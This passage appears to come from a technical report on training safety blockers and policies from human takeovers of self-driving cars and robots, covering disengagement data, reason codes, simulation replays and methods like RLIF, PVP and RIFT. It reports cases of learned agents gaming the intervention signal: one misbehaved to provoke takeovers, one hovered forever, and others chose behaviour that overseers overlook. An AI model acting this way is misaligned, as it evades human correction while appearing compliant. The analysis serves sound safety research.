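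Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, analysed the reports for 2022 and 2023. Drivers started 86% of the disengagements, some of them only out of caution. Companies gave distinct descriptions in just 4% of reports. Where the cause was known, Khan and colleagues sorted it into seven categories:

| Category | Share of known causes |
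|---|---|
| Predicting what other road users will do | 24% |
| Planning the car's path | 21% |
| Perception, such as detecting objects | 17% |
| System faults, such as failed hardware | 17% |
| Controlling the car | 11% |
| Locating the car | 9% |
| Causes outside the driving system | 1% |

These categories describe what the car did badly, not why the driver took over. A planning fault may put the car in front of a lorry or in the wrong lane for the airport. Both count as planning faults, but a blocker should learn about danger only from the first.

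Many disengagement reports don't name a fault. Khan and colleagues describe an earlier study of the 159,840 disengagements that companies reported from September 2014 to November 2018. Its researchers discarded about 147,000 of them, all from two companies that gave "operator takeover" as the cause of every disengagement a person had started. They also removed other cases, including planned tests of new features, which left 5,731 disengagements, less than 4% of the total.

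The problem continued in later years. *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025) covers about 39,000 disengagements, mostly from 2019 to 2022. The largest class, "operator takeover", accounts for 39% of them and doesn't include the reason for the takeover. Toyota, Apple and Mercedes-Benz supplied 61% of the disengagements, so a classifier trained on the pooled reports would mostly learn how those three companies tested and described their cars.

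### Why companies' figures are not comparable

The state gave companies no list of causes to choose from, so each used its own wording and level of detail. For the same kind of event, one company could report a "perception discrepancy" and another an "operator takeover".

Companies could also reasonably disagree about what to report. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, covered cases where the technology failed or where safe operation required the driver to take over immediately, so a takeover made out of courtesy didn't count. But the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the replacement rules describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions".

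Waymo's figures suggest how much the definition matters. Schwall and colleagues' simulations of its 6.1 million miles with trained operators predicted 29 contacts, in fewer than 0.1% of disengagements, which implies more than 29,000 disengagements. In Kohanpour and colleagues' data, Waymo reported only 1,016 to California over about four years. The roads and periods differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most disengagements never appeared in the state's reports.

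Companies also test on different roads and for different purposes. A team that sends its cars to the hardest junctions will record more takeovers than one that repeats an easy route. The California DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

Even comparing a company's disengagement rates from different years can mislead. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, points out that the developer Nuro went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The software may have become worse, but harder routes or more cautious drivers could have had the same effect. Conversely, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the disengagement rate may fall as drivers come to trust a car, even if the system hasn't changed.

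### The rules now in force

California adopted new rules in April 2026, which the department announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules end the old disengagement reports, which the department had concluded gave no meaningful insight into safety.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to report every time a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably. Companies file the reports monthly and give the time, the location and a cause from a fixed list, which includes software or hardware issues, weather, construction and the actions of other road users. The department may also request up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before the event.

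A fixed list should make the stated causes more consistent. But someone at the company still has to decide whether a malfunction prompted the takeover, and the list doesn't include the driver's motive.

The new reports also leave out takeovers that a blocker could learn from. Suppose a car passes a group of children at its intended speed, and the driver takes over because a child might run into the road. The system hasn't malfunctioned, so the company doesn't have to report the takeover, but the situation may well be dangerous. An engineer who trains a blocker should therefore work from the company's full log, not just the takeovers reported to the state.

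The state also collects data on hard braking, which don't depend on anyone's motive. In the version the department outlined in February, an event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. These data could help find dangers that no overseer acted on, though cars also brake hard for no good reason.

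### Asking for a reason

The most direct remedy is a reason code, a short label that the overseer attaches to each intervention. Because an overseer can't fill in a form during a takeover, they can press one of two buttons, "danger" or "other", once the vehicle is under control, or say a few words for the software to record. Reviewers can add detail later. Khan and colleagues found that language models show promise for sorting written descriptions into categories, but no model can recover a reason the description leaves out.

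Asking overseers what they expected to happen next separates safety interventions from others better than asking for a cause. The Tesla driver who took over near a woman with a dog would have answered "an embarrassing turn", which shows that the takeover wasn't for safety. "Planning fault" would have been just as accurate but much less useful, because a planning fault can be either dangerous or merely embarrassing.

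The reasons drivers give at the time and the reasons reviewers assign in hindsight have different weaknesses. A test driver whose job is to prevent crashes may be reluctant to record that they took over out of impatience. A reviewer has no such motive, but can't see impatience on a video and may find a danger that the driver never noticed. It is best to keep both answers. If the driver recorded "other" but the reviewer sees a danger, the moment may deserve a danger label even though the danger wasn't why the driver took over.

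Small error rates matter when safety interventions are rare. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 takeovers are for safety. If overseers code 90% of those correctly and wrongly code 5% of the others as safety, the "safety" group contains 45 correct entries and about 48 wrong ones. That is far better than a log without codes, where 950 of the 1,000 entries would be wrong. The 93 entries would still be worth reviewing.

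A takeover coded as "other" may still have happened at an unsafe moment, since a driver in a hurry may not have considered the danger. The engineer can leave the last few seconds before such a takeover out of the training set and treat the earlier driving like any other stretch without a takeover.

### A classifier for each reason

Reason codes let the engineer train a separate classifier for each kind of takeover, or one network with an output for each. For example, one output estimates how likely a safety takeover is, and another estimates how likely a takeover for slow progress is. Only the safety output should block actions. Takeovers for other reasons would have made that output less accurate, but they can be used to train the others. A high score for slow progress could prompt the robot to try another approach or request help, and a high score for discomfort could make it drive more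 gently.

The safety classifier has to account for runs that ended early for reasons other than safety. Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian crossing 1,000 times. In 300 approaches, the driver takes over well before the crossing out of courtesy. In 35 of the other 700, the driver takes over at the last moment for safety. Dividing 35 by 1,000 gives a safety takeover rate of 3.5%, but nobody knows whether the 300 approaches that ended early would have needed a safety takeover. Dividing by the 700 that the car completed or nearly completed by itself gives 5%.

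Even 5% may be too low, because drivers take over out of courtesy when a pedestrian is waiting, and those are the approaches where the car was most likely to make a dangerous mistake. The engineer can reduce this bias by comparing only approaches with a pedestrian present. But if drivers take over every time someone is waiting, this comparison is impossible because the log contains no example of the car handling the situation alone.

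### Labels made by rules

Software can also decide whether a reason for taking over applies. In *AURA*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) developed a system that lets a person guide a delivery robot along pavements with simple instructions. They wanted to estimate how often a person would have to take over, but real takeovers vary too much from one test to the next, so they built an automatic judge with two separate criteria.

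The first check is for collision risk. The software draws the robot's planned path on the camera image at the robot's width and marks every pixel that shows an obstacle or other impassable area. If those pixels cover more than 10% of the path, the frame counts as requiring a takeover. The second check is whether the robot is following its instructions. A vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, compares the planned path with the one a human operator took and looks for problems such as a wrong turn or an unnecessary stop.

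A blocker could learn from labels like the first without learning to stop a robot that has merely taken a wrong turning. But Ma and colleagues don't keep the two reasons fully separate. Their prompt for the vision-language model also mentions obstacles, restricted areas and unsafe speed, and allows only "yes" or "no". A "yes" could therefore mean that the robot is about to hit someone or that it has missed a turning. Asking a separate question about each would fix this with little extra effort. Ma and colleagues used the labels to score navigation systems, so they did not test how well a blocker would learn from them.

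Rules are consistent and unaffected by impatience, but they also miss some dangers. Distant parts of a path take up few pixels, so a collision near its far end may stay below the 10% limit until the robot gets closer. The overlap test also uses a single image, so it can't detect that a pedestrian who is beside the path now will be on it in two seconds. Labels from this rule could be late for much the same dangers that overseers notice late.

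### Replaying what would have happened

Schwall and colleagues used simulations to estimate what would have happened if people had not taken over from Waymo's cars. If an engineer kept the danger label only for disengagements that led to contact in simulation, fewer than one in a thousand would keep it. That would remove nearly all the courtesy, navigation and test-plan takeovers, but it would leave only 29 dangerous examples, about a quarter of what Saunders and colleagues needed for the much simpler game of Pong. A blocker could hardly learn the range of dangers on public roads from so few examples.

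The result also depends on how the simulation models other people. Suppose a self-driving car pulls out in front of another car that is 30 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second. The other car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 18.75 metres to stop once braking begins. A simulated driver who reacts in 0.7 seconds travels 10.5 metres before braking and stops 0.75 metres short of the self-driving car. One who reacts in 1.5 seconds hits it at about 11.6 metres per second, or 42 km/h.

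A simulation that models only a driver who reacts quickly enough to avoid a collision will mark the takeover as unnecessary. Waymo's replays modelled one response per road user, so each replay gave a single outcome where a range was possible. This can also exaggerate danger, if the modelled person reacts more slowly than most people would.

A better method is to run each replay many times with different reaction times and braking strengths, and label it with the share of runs that end in harm. If 8 of 100 runs end in a collision, the label is 0.08. The reaction times have to include those of distracted drivers, or the share will be too low.

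### Cautious takeovers without a crash

Discarding every takeover that doesn't end in a simulated crash creates the opposite error. Suppose drivers take over 100 times in situations that each have a 5% chance of serious harm. Most people would want a blocker to act in these situations, even though about 95 would have ended without serious harm.

Relabelling those 95 as safe does no damage if the simulation reflects the true range of outcomes and the cut-off is low enough. About five replays will end in harm, so the blocker will score such situations at about 0.05, which is their real risk. But if other road users always react well in the simulation, all 100 replays will end safely, the score will fall to zero, and no cut-off will distinguish these situations from safe ones. A cut-off chosen for the original takeover labels would also miss the danger, because a score of 0.05 would be far below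 it.

Counting near misses as dangerous captures danger that would be missed if only collisions counted, and it adds dangerous examples to the training data. The engineer can record the smallest gap or the shortest time to collision in each replay, and treat very low values as dangerous. Some of the engineers in Betschinske and Peters' study judged close passes in a similar way. Whoever sets the acceptable risk for the blocker should also decide how low a value must be to count as dangerous.

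California's new rules also prevent simulations from having the last word. Companies must report system failures even if a simulation predicts that nothing would have happened. An engineer can follow the same principle by storing the overseer's reason and the replay result separately, so that neither overwrites the other:

| Overseer's reason | Replay shows harm or a near miss | Replay shows neither |
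|---|---|---|
| Safety | Label as dangerous | Send to a reviewer, and vary the behaviour of other road users |
| Anything else | Label as dangerous | Leave out of the blocker's danger labels |

Some takeovers made for other reasons turn out to have prevented harm. For example, a driver might take the wheel because they are in a hurry, two seconds before the car would have hit a cyclist, and prevent the collision without knowing it. Filtering by the driver's reason code would remove this example from the danger labels, but the replay restores it.

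## Training a policy on flawed interventions

Engineers can train the policy on interventions, instead of or alongside a blocker, so that the system makes fewer mistakes that need intervention. Label errors affect a policy differently from a blocker. A policy can sometimes learn to avoid a danger early even though people took over late, which a blocker trained on the same labels cannot do. But a policy also chooses where the system goes next, so it may settle into behaviour that draws no interventions because overseers overlook it or because it achieves nothing.

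A policy can be trained to copy what the person did during a takeover, trained with the takeover as a penalty for what the system did, or both. Copying, as in HG-DAgger, depends on how well people steer, while a penalty depends on how well they choose when to step in.

### Penalties alone

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies this driver learns to brake at the last moment rather than avoid the situation. RLIF instead gives a reward of −1 to the step just before each intervention and 0 to every other step, and uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to minimize these penalties.

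Reinforcement learning carries the penalty back to earlier steps. The learner estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards counting for less:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = reward + 0.99 × (best *Q* in the next state)

If a car is drifting and nothing can prevent a takeover 15 steps from now, the current value is −0.99^15, or about −0.86. If steering back now would instead prevent the takeover, that action has a value of 0, so the policy learns to steer back without anyone having to decide how far back the danger began. However, the learner needs experience of both drifting on and steering back, and the takeover has to follow the drift fairly reliably.

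Luo and colleagues assume that people are more likely to intervene when the policy's action is bad. Their simulated overseer intervenes with 95% probability if its own action would be better than the robot's by more than a tolerance δ, and with 5% probability otherwise. It judges this with a value function that is separate from its steering, so the researchers could vary judgement and skill independently. On a simulated two-legged walker, where 100 is the score of a reference expert, the trained policies scored as follows:

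| Overseer's own score when steering | RLIF, poor judge | RLIF, fair judge | RLIF, good judge | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 79 | 86 | 109 | 54 |
| About 20 | 34 | 67 | 103 | 12 |

A clumsy overseer with good judgement therefore trained a policy that steered far better than they did. Copying the overseer's actions can still work well if the overseer is skilled and does most of the steering. HG-DAgger, which copies those actions, scored 113 when the best overseer took over at random and controlled the walker 85% of the time.

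Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ min(shortfall of the overseer's standard, shortfall of the overseer's steering) + δε / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor for later rewards, and ε measures how often the policy's actions differ from the overseer's steering or standard. When γ is 0.99, the last term is 100δε, so small errors that a tolerant overseer lets pass can add up over a run. The proof assumes that the overseer follows the rule above when intervening, which a distracted person doesn't do.

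The method also worked with a real person. An operator with a 3D mouse supervised a robot arm that had to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance. After about 20 minutes, the arm succeeded in all 20 test trials. The arm took ten actions a second, so the method penalized the action a tenth of a second before the operator touched the mouse.

### Penalties and corrections together

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) introduces PVP, a method that uses both the person's decision to step in and what they did next. At each moment of human control, PVP trains the value *Q* of the person's action towards +1 and the value of the action the agent would have taken towards −1. It gives no rewards. For all recorded steps, it also trains *Q* towards the discounted best value in the next state. This spreads the +1 and −1 to moments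 without a takeover.

The researchers first considered a simpler scheme that gave +1 for human actions and −1 for the actions people overrode. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't use the −1, because nobody observes the state that the overridden action would have led to. With only the +1 for human control, the agent in a preliminary experiment learned to misbehave constantly so that people would always take over.

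PVP avoids this problem but handles late takeovers worse than RLIF does. Suppose a car drifts for two seconds before the driver corrects it. The correction has a value of +1, so the last step of the drift, which led to a state where that correction was available, gets a target of about 0.99. RLIF would penalize that step. Peng and colleagues treat uninterrupted actions as acceptable and don't model delay. They also assume that people are attentive throughout training and always demonstrate the desired action.

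PVP learns quickly when the supervision is good. In a driving simulator, its policy reached the destination in 86% of test runs after 40,000 training steps, compared with 5% for HG-DAgger after 51,000. When PVP did not spread values, its policy reached the destination in 22% of runs.

Another of their tests suggests that the way a policy acts affects how well people supervise it. In a second simulator, adding randomness to the agent's actions cut its success rate from 73% to 20%. Participants reported that the car oscillated and was hard to catch when it suddenly headed for the side of the road. The randomness may also have harmed learning directly, but people will take over later when a car swerves unpredictably than when it drifts steadily.

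In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) applied the method to real robots and added a term that makes the policy copy the person's actions, which they assume are optimal. Training took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision. A wheeled delivery robot in a corridor then got past static obstacles in 85% of trials and walking people in 90%, compared with 50% and 45% for a policy that only copied demonstrations. Since the real-robot tests included no other method that learns from takeovers, they don't show how much the penalties contributed. The person supervising also had to stay attentive for only about seven minutes, which is much easier than staying attentive for a whole shift.

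### Earlier takeovers through forecasts

The methods described so far do nothing to reduce the overseer's delay. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, try to shorten it by showing the agent's predicted path over the next ten steps, or one second, on the overseer's screen. The overseer can take over when the predicted path leads to a crash, before the car is in danger.

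An early takeover creates a new problem, because the policy gets no examples from the dangerous states that the person avoided. Cai and colleagues fill the gap with predicted states. At the moment of the takeover and at each of the next *L* predicted states, they record that the person's action *a*⁺ is better than the agent's action *a*⁻. The policy π learns from these pairs by reducing

−ln σ(0.1 ln π(*a*⁺ | *s*) − 0.1 ln π(*a*⁻ | *s*))

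where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the person's action becomes more likely than the agent's. The policy also copies the person's steering directly.

The choice of *L* resembles the choice of a window before a takeover, except that it extends forward in time. If *L* is too small, the data covers too few dangerous states. If it is too large, the method applies a correction where the person would have done something else, such as steering left when the car has already passed the gap. Cai and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall grows at most in proportion to

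√(training error + error in the copied corrections) + mismatch between recorded and visited states

Raising *L* increases the error in the corrections but reduces the mismatch. In the driving simulator, *L* = 4 (0.4 seconds) worked best.

With a real person supervising 10,000 steps, the policy succeeded in 76% of test runs, compared with 46% for PVP and 1% for the fixed window of Spencer and colleagues. The person also had to steer for only 2,900 steps, compared with 4,900 for PVP. The learning rule matters as well as the display. When a program supervised instead of a person, the full method succeeded in 81% of runs, and a version that only copied the program's steering succeeded in 42%.

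The forecast can also miss dangers. The simplest version assumes that other road users stay where they are, so it can't show that a pedestrian is about to step into the road. The display shows a safe path in green, and an overseer who relies on the colour may stop looking for dangers that the forecast omits. Cai and colleagues also assume that the person always knows the best correction, and they ran all their experiments in simulation.

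### Takeovers as examples

HIL-SERL, the method in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), stores demonstrations and takeovers together as experience for reinforcement learning, according to *ReF-HIL* (2026). When Guo, Dong and colleagues tested it in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), the robot received a reward for completing the task. In that setup, a takeover shows the learner actions to try, and the reward determines whether they were worth trying. A badly timed or clumsy takeover should therefore do less damage than in RLIF or PVP.

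But somebody has to define success, and the robot has to explore. A reward for success alone also doesn't reflect near misses, so a robot arm that swings past a person's head on the way to the socket still earns the full reward. Guo and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, tested HIL-SERL with two hours of human data, and it plugged a connector into its socket in only one of 30 trials. More data might have changed the result.

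### A lander that never lands

A policy that never triggers an intervention may still be useless. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* shows this in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land gently. The simulated overseer ends the run if the craft descends too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground.

The paper explains the problem geometrically. It describes a policy by its visitation distribution *d*(*s*, *a*), the share of time the policy spends taking action *a* in state *s*, with later steps counting for less. If φ(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the overseer intervenes there, the policy's intervention rate is

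*I*(*d*) = Σ *d*(*s*, *a*) φ(*s*, *a*)

The distributions that policies can produce form a polytope, a many-sided solid. Because *I* is a weighted sum, it is lowest on a face of this solid, which may be a corner, an edge or a whole side. If the overseer stops every action that differs from the best one, that face is a single corner, and the learner can learn the whole task by avoiding interventions. If the overseer stops only fast descents near the ground, the face contains policies that land, policies that hover, and every mixture of the two. These all have an intervention rate of zero, so the penalties don't favor landing over hovering.

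RLIF chooses among them using a small bonus for varied actions in its learning algorithm. This bonus is unrelated to the task, and the trained policies differed widely from run to run. The paper also proves that no fixed rule for choosing one policy from such a face can be right for every task, so choosing correctly requires more information.

The proposed method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), takes it from an earlier policy π₀, which usually comes from imitating demonstrations. RIFT maximizes

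Σ γ^*t* [−φ(*sₜ*, *aₜ*) − ω KL(π(*sₜ*) ‖ π₀(*sₜ*))]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. The weight ω sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the earlier one, and was 0.001 in Lunar Lander. When ω is very small, avoiding interventions comes first. Among the ways to do that, training favours actions the earlier policy would have chosen, as if each action earned a reward of ln π₀(*a* | *s*). An action the earlier policy chose 90% of the time earns −0.1, and one it chose 1% of the time earns −4.6. Since the earlier policy usually tried to land, hovering forever builds up a large penalty.

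If training finds the exact optimum, the new policy's intervention rate is lower than the earlier policy's, or equal if the earlier policy had already reached the minimum. This guarantee does not extend to success at the task.

Reinforcement learning normally assigns no future value to a run that has ended, so if the software records a stop as the end of a run, the policy loses any reward it might have earned afterwards. In experiments that recorded stops this way, the policy learned to avoid them even with the penalty set to zero, and its success rate collapsed. RIFT therefore adds the estimated value of the next state to the penalty, as if the run had continued.

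### Late, missed and needless stops

The researchers then made the overseer unreliable. The table gives the share of successful landings. RLIF here is their own version, RIFT with ω set to zero.

| Error in the overseer's stops | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Every stop comes 8 steps late | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Every stop comes 20 steps late | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Every stop comes 32 steps late | 0.01 | 0.99 |
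| Overseer misses 80% of due stops | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Overseer misses 99% of due stops | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Overseer needlessly stops 80% of good runs | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Overseer needlessly stops 99% of good runs | 0.59 | 0.61 |

RLIF's performance declines unevenly with delay, and most of its figures have 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.2, but the collapse at 32 steps is clear. At that delay, the penalty falls on an action long after the mistake, which makes it hard to learn the connection between them. RIFT can rely on what the earlier policy learned about landing.

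Missed stops mainly weaken the penalty. If the overseer misses a share *m* of due stops at random, the average penalty for a bad action shrinks from −1 to −(1 − *m*), but bad actions are still penalized more than good ones. The run also continues after a miss, so the learner gets data on what happens next. The 99% miss rate is less extreme than it sounds, because the overseer gets a new chance at every step. If a danger lasts 100 steps, the probability of at least one stop is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. This calculation assumes that misses are independent, so it doesn't apply to an overseer who looks at a phone for the whole danger.

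A needless stop ends the run, so the learner gets no data from the steps that would have followed. Suppose a good landing takes 200 steps and the overseer has a 2.3% chance of needlessly stopping the run at each step. Only about 10% of good runs reach the halfway point, and 1% reach the ground. The learner has plenty of data about the start of the descent and almost none about touching down. At this error rate, RIFT did not measurably outperform RLIF in the test. A needless takeover usually loses less data, because the person steers for a while and hands back control, so the record still includes the later part of the run.

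An overseer who was consistently too cautious did less harm than one who made random needless stops. In one test, the overseer's limit on descent speed was so strict that it ruled out an expert policy's way of landing. RIFT learned to descend more slowly than either the expert or the earlier policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. But when the overseer's rule covered only horizontal position, and so did not guard against hitting the ground, some of the trained policies crashed.

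These results depend on the earlier policy. When that policy had learned only from the intervention penalty, it landed in nearly half of runs, and RIFT barely changed that rate. The overseers were also programs, and their errors were either a constant delay or independent random mistakes, neither of which matches a person who reacts slowly to gradual faults and quickly to abrupt ones.

RIFT's robustness doesn't carry over to a blocker trained on the same labels. When every stop came 32 steps late, the policy trained with RIFT still landed because the earlier policy could already land to some extent. A blocker has no such ability to fall back on, so it would learn to act 32 steps late. Even for the policy, the test measured successful landings, not how early it detected danger.

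### An operator's slow pace

Policies that copy people also learn habits unrelated to danger or the task. People who control a robot arm remotely tend to make small, slow movements near the target. Guo and colleagues noticed this while training a small network to correct a large robot model whose weights stay fixed. The network's output is added to the model's action, so the obvious training label is the operator's action minus the model's. Training on that label makes the robot copy the operator's slow speed as well as the path.

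Guo and colleagues keep the operator's path but not the operator's speed. After the takeover, the software starts from the robot's position at each step and measures along the recorded path for the distance the model would have moved the robot. The point it reaches replaces the operator's action in the label. For example, suppose the operator moved the arm by 2, 3, 2 and 3 millimetres, and the model would have moved it 6 millimetres in the first step. The first two movements cover 5 millimetres, so the new target lies halfway along the third. If the remaining path is too short, the target is its end point.

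In a simulated task where a robot had to place a soft pad, the model succeeded in 57.5% of runs by itself, 77.5% with corrections at the operator's pace and 95.0% with the new labels. Removing the operator's pace from the labels improved the pad's overlap with its target area more, from 47.3% to 80.4%. The test was small, but it isolates the effect of this change.

The method assumes that the controls, not the task, determine the operator's pace. That is reasonable for a pad, but an operator who slows down beside a person's hand is making a safety correction. If a driver takes over only to brake, the change in pace is the entire correction, and this method would remove it. An engineer could restore the robot's normal pace only for takeovers that the operator has coded as unrelated to safety.

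Guo and colleagues also treat every moment without a takeover as approval. They use the network's own output in those moments as its training label, with a lower weight than most corrections. If the operator overlooks a mistake, training reinforces it.

### When to train a policy, a blocker or both

Training the policy is most worthwhile when it often makes mistakes that people know how to correct. Copying people's corrections works if they are skilled, while penalising the behaviour that led to a takeover suits people who recognise trouble but steer badly. If the penalties cover only part of the task, the engineer also needs an earlier policy or a reward for doing the task. Takeovers prompted by slow progress, like those in *Q-OIL*, can help train a policy, but they would teach a blocker to stop a robot for hesitating.

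Late takeovers are another reason to train the policy. Even if humans take over too late for a blocker to learn anything useful, a policy may still learn to avoid approaching the danger, as long as the record contains runs that took a different route.

A blocker is more suitable when a single mistake is unacceptable and stopping is safe. As in the Pong experiment, a blocker with fixed weights doesn't forget a danger as a policy can, and it can oversee several policies. In fast traffic, a sudden stop may cause a collision, so a car's blocker needs a safe action to substitute, and it becomes more important to train the policy to avoid dangerous situations.

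Using both is best when the system will keep learning, because the blocker can limit the damage while the policy explores. However, the blocker's false alarms then affect training. If each one ends the run, even a rate of 2% per step can keep the policy from reaching most of the task, as in the lander example. Replacing the blocked action with a safe one and letting the run continue, as in HIRL, preserves more experience from later in the run.

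A policy and a blocker that learn from the same record will both tend to miss the hazards it leaves out. In the warehouse example, where overseers mostly miss cables, a policy that learns to avoid takeovers may choose routes that cross cables because those routes draw fewer penalties, and a blocker trained on the same takeovers won't stop it. The blocker therefore needs some labels from another source, such as reviewers who look specifically for cables. It also needs new labels whenever the policy's behavior changes, because its original examples came from the old policy's mistakes.

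## Auditing the labels and testing the blocker against outcomes

As the example with ten decisions a second showed, a blocker scores higher on held-out labels when it repeats its overseers' mistakes. To decide whether a blocker can replace or assist an overseer, an engineer needs labels that other people have checked and hazards whose timing is known.

### What 99% agreement can hide

Suppose a delivery robot drives itself for ten hours under supervision, and a blocker judges the recording once a second, making 36,000 judgements. The recording contains 40 hazards. Each leads to harm six seconds after it begins unless someone reacts, and stopping the robot prevents the harm only within the first four seconds. The overseers took over after three seconds in 10 hazards and after five seconds in 20, when it was too late to stop but they could still steer clear. They missed the other 10, where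 passers-by avoided harm by jumping aside. The label is "dangerous" only for the second in which an overseer took over.

| Blocker | Agreement with the labels | Hazards stopped in time | Stopped in time among the 10 the overseers overlooked | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 99.9% | 0 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the overseers | 99.0% | 8 of 40 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Acts one second after onset | 98.7% | 32 of 40 | 8 | 3.6 |

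The copying blocker reproduces 26 of the 30 takeovers, but 18 of those come at five seconds, when stopping no longer helps. It also flags 356 harmless seconds, in 36 stops. The early blocker flags the same harmless seconds, and its agreement falls further for every second it acts before an overseer. It therefore has the lowest agreement even though it is the most useful blocker, while the blocker that does nothing has the highest.

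Classifiers in other fields show a similar reversal. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets. On the mislabelled examples, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected labels less often. Correcting the errors didn't change the overall ranking of the models, but on one image benchmark a modest increase in errors would have put the worse of two networks ahead.

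*TriDrive* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to train a system that warns inattentive drivers. One model learned to reproduce the warnings that an existing driver-assistance system had logged, and the other learned from people's judgements of when a warning was appropriate. When tested on human judgements, the first scored 0.563 and the second 0.725, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second model had an advantage because its training labels were the same kind as the test labels, but the first model's score shows that even accurately reproducing flawed logs may be of little use for predicting when people consider a warning appropriate.

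### Finding the wrong labels

An audit can start with the frames where the classifier and the label disagree, as Saunders and colleagues did for their Atari blockers. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) formalizes this comparison. The method needs a score for every example from a model that didn't train on it, which the engineer can get by splitting the data into parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the others. Each run in the takeover records should stay within one part, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and a model trained on one has in effect trained on the next.

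The method then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average score for that class among examples labelled with it. If moments labelled "dangerous" have an average danger score of 0.3, a moment labelled "safe" with a danger score of 0.35 is a suspected miss, although a cut-off of 0.5 would not have flagged it. If moments labelled "safe" have an average safety score of 0.98, a moment labelled "dangerous" with a safety score of 0.99 is a suspected false alarm. Counting the suspected misses and false alarms gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong in each direction.

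People need to review the suspect labels before anyone changes or deletes them. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller showed each suspect label to five people. An average of 51% across the ten datasets were real errors, but in one image dataset only 54 of 275 were. On that dataset, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors the method flagged didn't match those people recognised.

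Confident learning also assumes that the chance of a labeling error depends only on the true class. Overseers violate this assumption when they overlook one kind of hazard much more than another. In the warehouse example, where people missed nine in ten dangerous encounters with cables, a very dangerous cable encounter had a score of only 0.082. The many wrong "safe" labels on such encounters are consistent with that low score, so the method doesn't flag them. The few correct "dangerous" labels conflict with it and would appear near the top of a list sorted by disagreement with the score. Automatically deleting the flagged labels could therefore remove the only evidence that cables are dangerous.

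The audit therefore also needs a random sample, which includes moments where the classifier and the overseers made the same mistake. Because hazards are rare, the sample must be large. Reviewing a random hour of the delivery robot's ten hours would uncover, on average, one of the 10 hazards that the overseers missed. The engineer can find more by sampling heavily from periods when attention was probably low, such as the end of a shift, and from places where similar robots have had accidents. The engineer then weights each clip to correct for the uneven sampling. If the engineer reviews half of the late-shift clips and a tenth of the rest, a hazard in a late-shift clip counts as 2 and one elsewhere counts as 10.

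### Hindsight in the review

Reviewers have time to replay a clip, so they can mark when a danger began more carefully than an overseer can. But knowing the outcome changes their judgement. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people rated an outcome as 61% likely on average when told to judge with hindsight, and 50% likely when told to judge as if they didn't know it. The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists three attempts to repeat a 1975 experiment on hindsight bias. One succeeded and two failed.

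Those experiments concern judgements about written events, and the effect on images may be harder to undo. Medical Xpress (2023) describes a study in which radiologists read the noisiest versions of a mammogram better after seeing a clear version. Similarly, a reviewer who has watched a cyclist emerge from behind a van may see the cyclist in earlier frames where nobody else could. Asking the reviewer to ignore the ending wouldn't remove that advantage, so it is safer to hide the ending until the reviewer has marked an onset.

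The person who prepares the clips can also reveal the outcome to reviewers. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* describes the same problem in medical trials, where a committee that doesn't know which treatment a patient received may read a summary by someone who does. If an engineer who knows the outcome starts every dangerous clip just before the trouble, reviewers will learn to recognize those clips by where they start. Software should choose the start and end points by a rule that doesn't depend on the outcome.

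Hindsight still helps establish whether a danger was real. Reviewers can first watch the clip without its ending and mark when they would have acted, then watch the rest and revise their answer. The first mark is the better estimate of onset, because the danger must be recognisable at onset. The second can reveal a hazard that nobody recognised at the time but that the blocker's sensors might still detect. A large gap between the two marks means the overseer's delay was partly unavoidable.

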